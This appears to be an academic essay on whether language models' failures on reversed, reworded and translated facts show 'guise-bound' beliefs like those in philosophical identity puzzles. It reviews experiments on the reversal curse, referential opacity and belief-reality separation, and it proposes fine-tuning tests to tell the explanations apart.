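A model may state a fact correctly without using the same information for anything else, so a correct answer does not establish a standing attitude. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) told small models the colour of an object and a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They then searched each model's internal activity for a few directions that controlled the colour it reported. When they replaced the activity along those directions with activity from a prompt about another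 colour, Qwen2.5-3B always reported the new colour but never changed its answer about who should get the object. Other directions controlled that answer. The separation was less clean in a second model, Falcon3-3B, and both the colour and the rule were in the context. Still, the experiment shows why testers should check what a model infers from a fact as well as whether it states the fact.

If a model answers one form of a question and not the other, there are also five rival explanations:

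| Explanation | What would distinguish it from a guise-bound belief |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact in that form | Learning that the forms are equivalent doesn't help |
| Its belief is fragmented | It agrees at once that the forms are equivalent, and a reminder may bring out the answer |
| Sampling noise | Its answers vary as much when the wording stays the same |
| It reads the two questions differently | Clarifying the question removes the difference |
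| It has no belief | It doesn't use the answer elsewhere, even in the form it gets right |

The first two can be hard to tell apart, since a one-way link from the son to the mother can be described as either. The model does not represent one thing as two in either case.

### Reversed facts

The invented celebrities are the hardest reversal case for a guise theorist, because "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" already states that Barrington and the director are the same person. The man who reads the chess column has never come across the statement that Bill is W. J. Orton, but the fine-tuned GPT-3 models were trained on 30 wordings of the statement that Barrington is the director. If a model did not realise that Barrington was the director, it would lack the belief that it was supposed to have in the forward form.

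After training, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one when the question was reversed. This rules out sampling noise as the explanation for the failure and makes a faint memory of the fact unlikely. It isn't evidence against the view that beliefs are tied to guises, since Lois can see Superman lift a car without coming to think that Clark Kent is any stronger.

Other results do count against guises as an explanation. Models usually reverse a fact correctly when it is in the context, so they can handle both forms and treat them as equivalent there. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that teaching models the equivalence with thousands of examples didn't help them reverse stored facts, whereas Lois needs to learn only once that Clark Kent is Superman.

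Lois's task also differs from the one in the standard reversal test. She considers the complete sentence "Clark Kent is strong" and rejects it. To answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", GPT-4 has to supply a missing name. It isn't given a complete proposition to accept or reject, under any guise, so failing to produce the name is not withholding belief.

A fairer test would present the whole reversed sentence. Multiple-choice questions come close because they include the right name among the options. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, models did no worse on reverse questions than on forward ones when they had options to choose from. Jack similarly recognises the name even though he can't produce it.

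Lin and colleagues' models could name Uriah Hawthorne outright as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" but often failed to pick him from a list. This looks more like Lois's case, since the models seemed to accept a proposition in one test and reject it in the other. But the two tests use the same name and description and differ in the task, as with Elga and Rayo's witnesses, so the models' way of thinking of Hawthorne need not have changed.

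### An access table for GPT-4

Elga and Rayo's access tables describe reversal better than guises do. Here is one for GPT-4 and the fact that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother:

| Elicitation condition | What GPT-4 can use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The question names Cruise and asks for his mother | She is Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Observed |
| The question names Pfeiffer and asks for her son | Nothing relevant | Observed |
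| The context states who Cruise's mother is, and the question asks for Pfeiffer's son | He is Tom Cruise | Berglund and colleagues' report that GPT-4 reverses facts in its context |
| The question names Pfeiffer and lists Cruise among four possible sons | He is Tom Cruise | Prediction from tests of other models |
| The question asks whether Cruise is Pfeiffer's son | He is | Prediction |

GPT-4 can use the fact when the words "Tom Cruise" are in its context, and this rule covers all five rows. The table therefore makes predictions as well as recording results, and the last two rows could turn out to be wrong.

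Lois's table would divide differently. Whatever the task, she would express her belief that he is strong when asked about Superman, but not when asked about Clark Kent. Even if asked whether Superman and Clark Kent are both strong, she would say that only Superman is.

Elga and Rayo judge belief by the whole table, so the two predicted rows also matter to whether GPT-4 has the belief at all. If GPT-4 fails only when it has to produce Cruise's name unaided, there is a fair case that it believes the fact. The case would be much weaker if it also denied that Cruise was Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

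### Two replies for the guise theorist

A guise theorist can point out that, on Salmon's definition, assent under one guise is enough for belief. If "Pfeiffer is a parent of Cruise" and "Cruise is a child of Pfeiffer" express the same proposition, then GPT-4 believes that Cruise is a child of Pfeiffer, whatever it answers when asked for her children. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the reversal curse that the model lacks the belief. But having a belief under at least one guise is compatible with almost any failure to use it. By the same definition, Jack believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, and no guise explains why he can't name her.

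The more serious reply is that a model that connects two names when both are on the page may not connect them in memory. Its weights might contain two unconnected representations of Mary Stone, one for reading her name and one for writing it, and experiments by Wang and Sun provide some evidence that they do. Wang and Sun observe that people, by contrast, connect even separate descriptions of Paris, as the host of the 2024 Olympics and as the centre of the French Revolution, with a single concept.

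This explanation may be right about the mechanism, and it resembles the case of Peter, who has two ways of thinking of Paderewski although he knows only one name for him. But Peter will say that there are two men called Paderewski, and he will refuse to apply what he knows about the pianist to the politician. Wang and Sun's results don't show a model treating Mary Stone as two people. Reading a name and preparing to write it are steps in producing an answer, and there is no evidence that they are two ways in which a person appears to the model.

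The proposal would also assign one guise for reading and another for writing to everything the model had learned about, even when the model had made no mistake about identity. "Guise" would then mean little more than "condition under which the model can use the information", and would again fail to distinguish Lois's case from Jack's.

### Reworded questions

The evidence from paraphrases is mixed, because most paraphrases keep the names and change only the words around them. A guise would then have to attach to those words, as it might for people who think a fortnight is ten days. A model might know where Oasis played their first gig but not where they made their debut, and it might think these could be different occasions. Consistency scores don't show that this is happening, since noise and near-ties between answers can also change a model's response.

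A model may also treat two wordings as different questions. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models statements such as "I believe that X", followed by "Do I believe that X?". The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when X was true. The gap rose to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were 14 points less accurate when X was true.

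The models had often answered whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it. On false claims, they were right 25.1% of the time when they checked the facts in their written reasoning, compared with 75.8% when they didn't. Hard prompts could have caused both the checking and the errors, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four expressions of belief such as "think" and "suppose". The experiment concerns the user's beliefs, not the model's, but it shows how a model can seem inconsistent about one question when it is answering two, and how a single clarifying instruction can reveal this.

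A guise-bound belief is more likely when a description replaces a name. A model might correctly state where Yuri Gagarin was born but fail when asked where "the first person in space" was born. If it also couldn't name the first person in space, it would lack the link between the name and the description. If it could name him when asked, but didn't use this to answer the birthplace question, it would be more like Jack.

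### Translated names

Failures across languages are the closest parallel to Kripke's Pierre case. In Liu and colleagues' tests, models did badly on facts involving names they couldn't translate, and adding the subject's English name tended to help. A model might name the capital of France correctly in English but not in Japanese because it doesn't connect the Japanese name for France with the English one. If so, its belief would be tied to a guise in the full sense.

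The name could cause the failure in other ways, however. Pierre knows a good deal about the city under each name, including what his own part of London looks like. A model that has learned nothing under the Japanese name is more like someone who has never heard of London. Two further questions would help to separate the possibilities:

| Does the model know other facts under the Japanese name? | Can it match the two names when asked? | Likely explanation |
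|---|---|---|
| No | No | It never learned the Japanese name |
| Yes | No | A guise-bound belief, as with Pierre |
| Yes | Yes | It never learned the fact in Japanese, or it can't reach it from the Japanese name |

The case in the last row may be common, since Gemma 12B often failed to answer correctly in both languages even when it could translate a name in the fact. But in some of those cases it may have been able to translate only the answer, not the subject, so we can't tell from Liu and colleagues' figures how many were like Pierre's.

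Guises are a poor explanation for the different positions that models take on the war in Ukraine, since a large commercial model can presumably recognize that the Russian and Ukrainian names for Crimea refer to the same place.

### Understanding other people's guises

A model could understand that Lois doesn't know Clark Kent is Superman without having guise-bound beliefs of its own, and the reverse is also possible. Most of the relevant experiments test whether models understand other people's beliefs.

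Verbs such as "believes" and "wants" create what philosophers call referential opacity, where replacing a name with another expression for the same thing can make a true sentence false. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) tested whether GPT-2-XL and BERT-large represented this. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent, but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" may not be, because she might not know that he went to space. The researchers kept only pairs where the model itself could match the name to the description.

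The researchers trained a classifier to tell equivalent sentence pairs from non-equivalent ones using the models' internal representations. It scored 100%, but it could have done this just by spotting verbs like "wants". They therefore joined a clause containing such a verb to one without, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed either "Lao" or "Yuri Gagarin". Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, no better than guessing. They also compared the sentence representations without a classifier and found no sign of the distinction.

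Both models are very old now. The test is harder than it looks, because "She wants to meet the first person in space" can also mean that she wants to meet a particular man, who was in fact the first person in space. On that reading, the two sentences are equivalent. Wu and colleagues expect that people without training would also judge such pairs equivalent, and they report that further training on labelled examples might teach models the distinction.

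*LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) goes further and claims that neural networks cannot handle contexts of this general kind at all. One of its examples is "It will always be the case that … is 5". This is true if the gap is filled with "2 + 3", but it may be false with "the number of UN countries with veto power", since the UN could add a member with a veto. The claim rests on a few examples of wrong answers and on the idea that networks respond only to what an expression stands for. That idea seems backwards, because a language model receives two expressions for the same thing as different tokens. If anything, it has to learn when it may treat them alike.

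Newer models can distinguish a character's belief from reality. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested models on sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red". The models had to complete statements about what Anna thinks and about the cup itself. In a harder version, two people painted the cup but Carol saw only one of them do it, and the model had to work out which colour she believed it was. Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved this version whichever painter came first, and three with about 3 billion did not.

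Models seem to use similar mechanisms to distinguish reality from paintings, dreams and the past. Steele and colleagues found directions that controlled a model's answers for one kind of context and applied them to the others. Across three model families, the transferred directions gave on average 71% to 89% as much control as directions trained for the target context, with random directions counted as zero. Belief did not stand out from the other contexts. This fits the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's theory, which explains opacity by a general principle about how words refer across contexts.

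But none of these sentences replaces one name with another for the same thing, and Steele and colleagues say they did not test opacity. A model could answer correctly about Anna's cup and still conclude that Lois believes Clark Kent is strong. A proper test would use invented characters with secret identities, so that the model could not rely on stories it had read. It should also ask what the character would say, because "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is true on Salmon's theory of belief reports, and a model that accepted the sentence might be interpreting it that way rather than misunderstanding Lois.

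### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One experiment would be to fine-tune a model on some facts about Daphne Barrington, including that she was born in Leeds, and on other facts about a novelist called Nell Ashby. We would check that the model can answer questions about each woman and doesn't take them to be the same person. We would then train it on one more fact, that Nell Ashby is Daphne Barrington's pen name, and ask it where Nell Ashby was born.

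| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The model answers "Leeds" after training on the pen name | Its belief was guise-bound, and the identity was what it lacked |
| It answers "Leeds" only when the pen name is in its context | It can apply an identity in front of it but not one stored in its weights |
| It fails even then | It has trouble combining a stored fact with a new one |

The experiment's training text should state the identity in both orders, since the reversal curse could otherwise keep the model from connecting one name to the other. A second group of facts should link the names by a relation other than identity, for example by saying that Ashby is Barrington's dentist. If the model then says that Ashby was also born in Leeds, it is only carrying information over between names that appear together. The same design would work for translation, using a Japanese name and an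 English name that the model can't initially match.

Hints could help distinguish between the explanations of reversal failures. We would train a model on the fact that one invented person is the parent of another, then give the parent's name and ask for the child, adding one of two hints. Stating that anyone who has this person as a parent is this person's child should help a model that doesn't recognise the equivalence. Saying something about the child, such as that he is a film actor, should help a model that needs a cue, because it can recall actors and check who their parents are. We would also test irrelevant text of the same length to measure how much of any improvement came just from a longer prompt, since Gekhman and colleagues found that even filler can raise accuracy.

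We could also ask the model whether complete reversed sentences are true, mixing in false ones about equally familiar people. A model with a guise-bound belief should classify them no better than chance, and should answer that a sentence could be true and its reverse false. If it classifies them correctly, its difficulty is in producing the name.

None of this would show whether a missing answer is absent from the weights or stored there but not retrieved. Measuring how quickly the model learns the reverse sentence could help tell which. If the model needs as much training to learn the true pairing as to learn a false one between equally familiar names, the forward training probably stored nothing that helps with the reverse question. Learning the true pairing faster would suggest that the weights already held something the question had failed to elicit.
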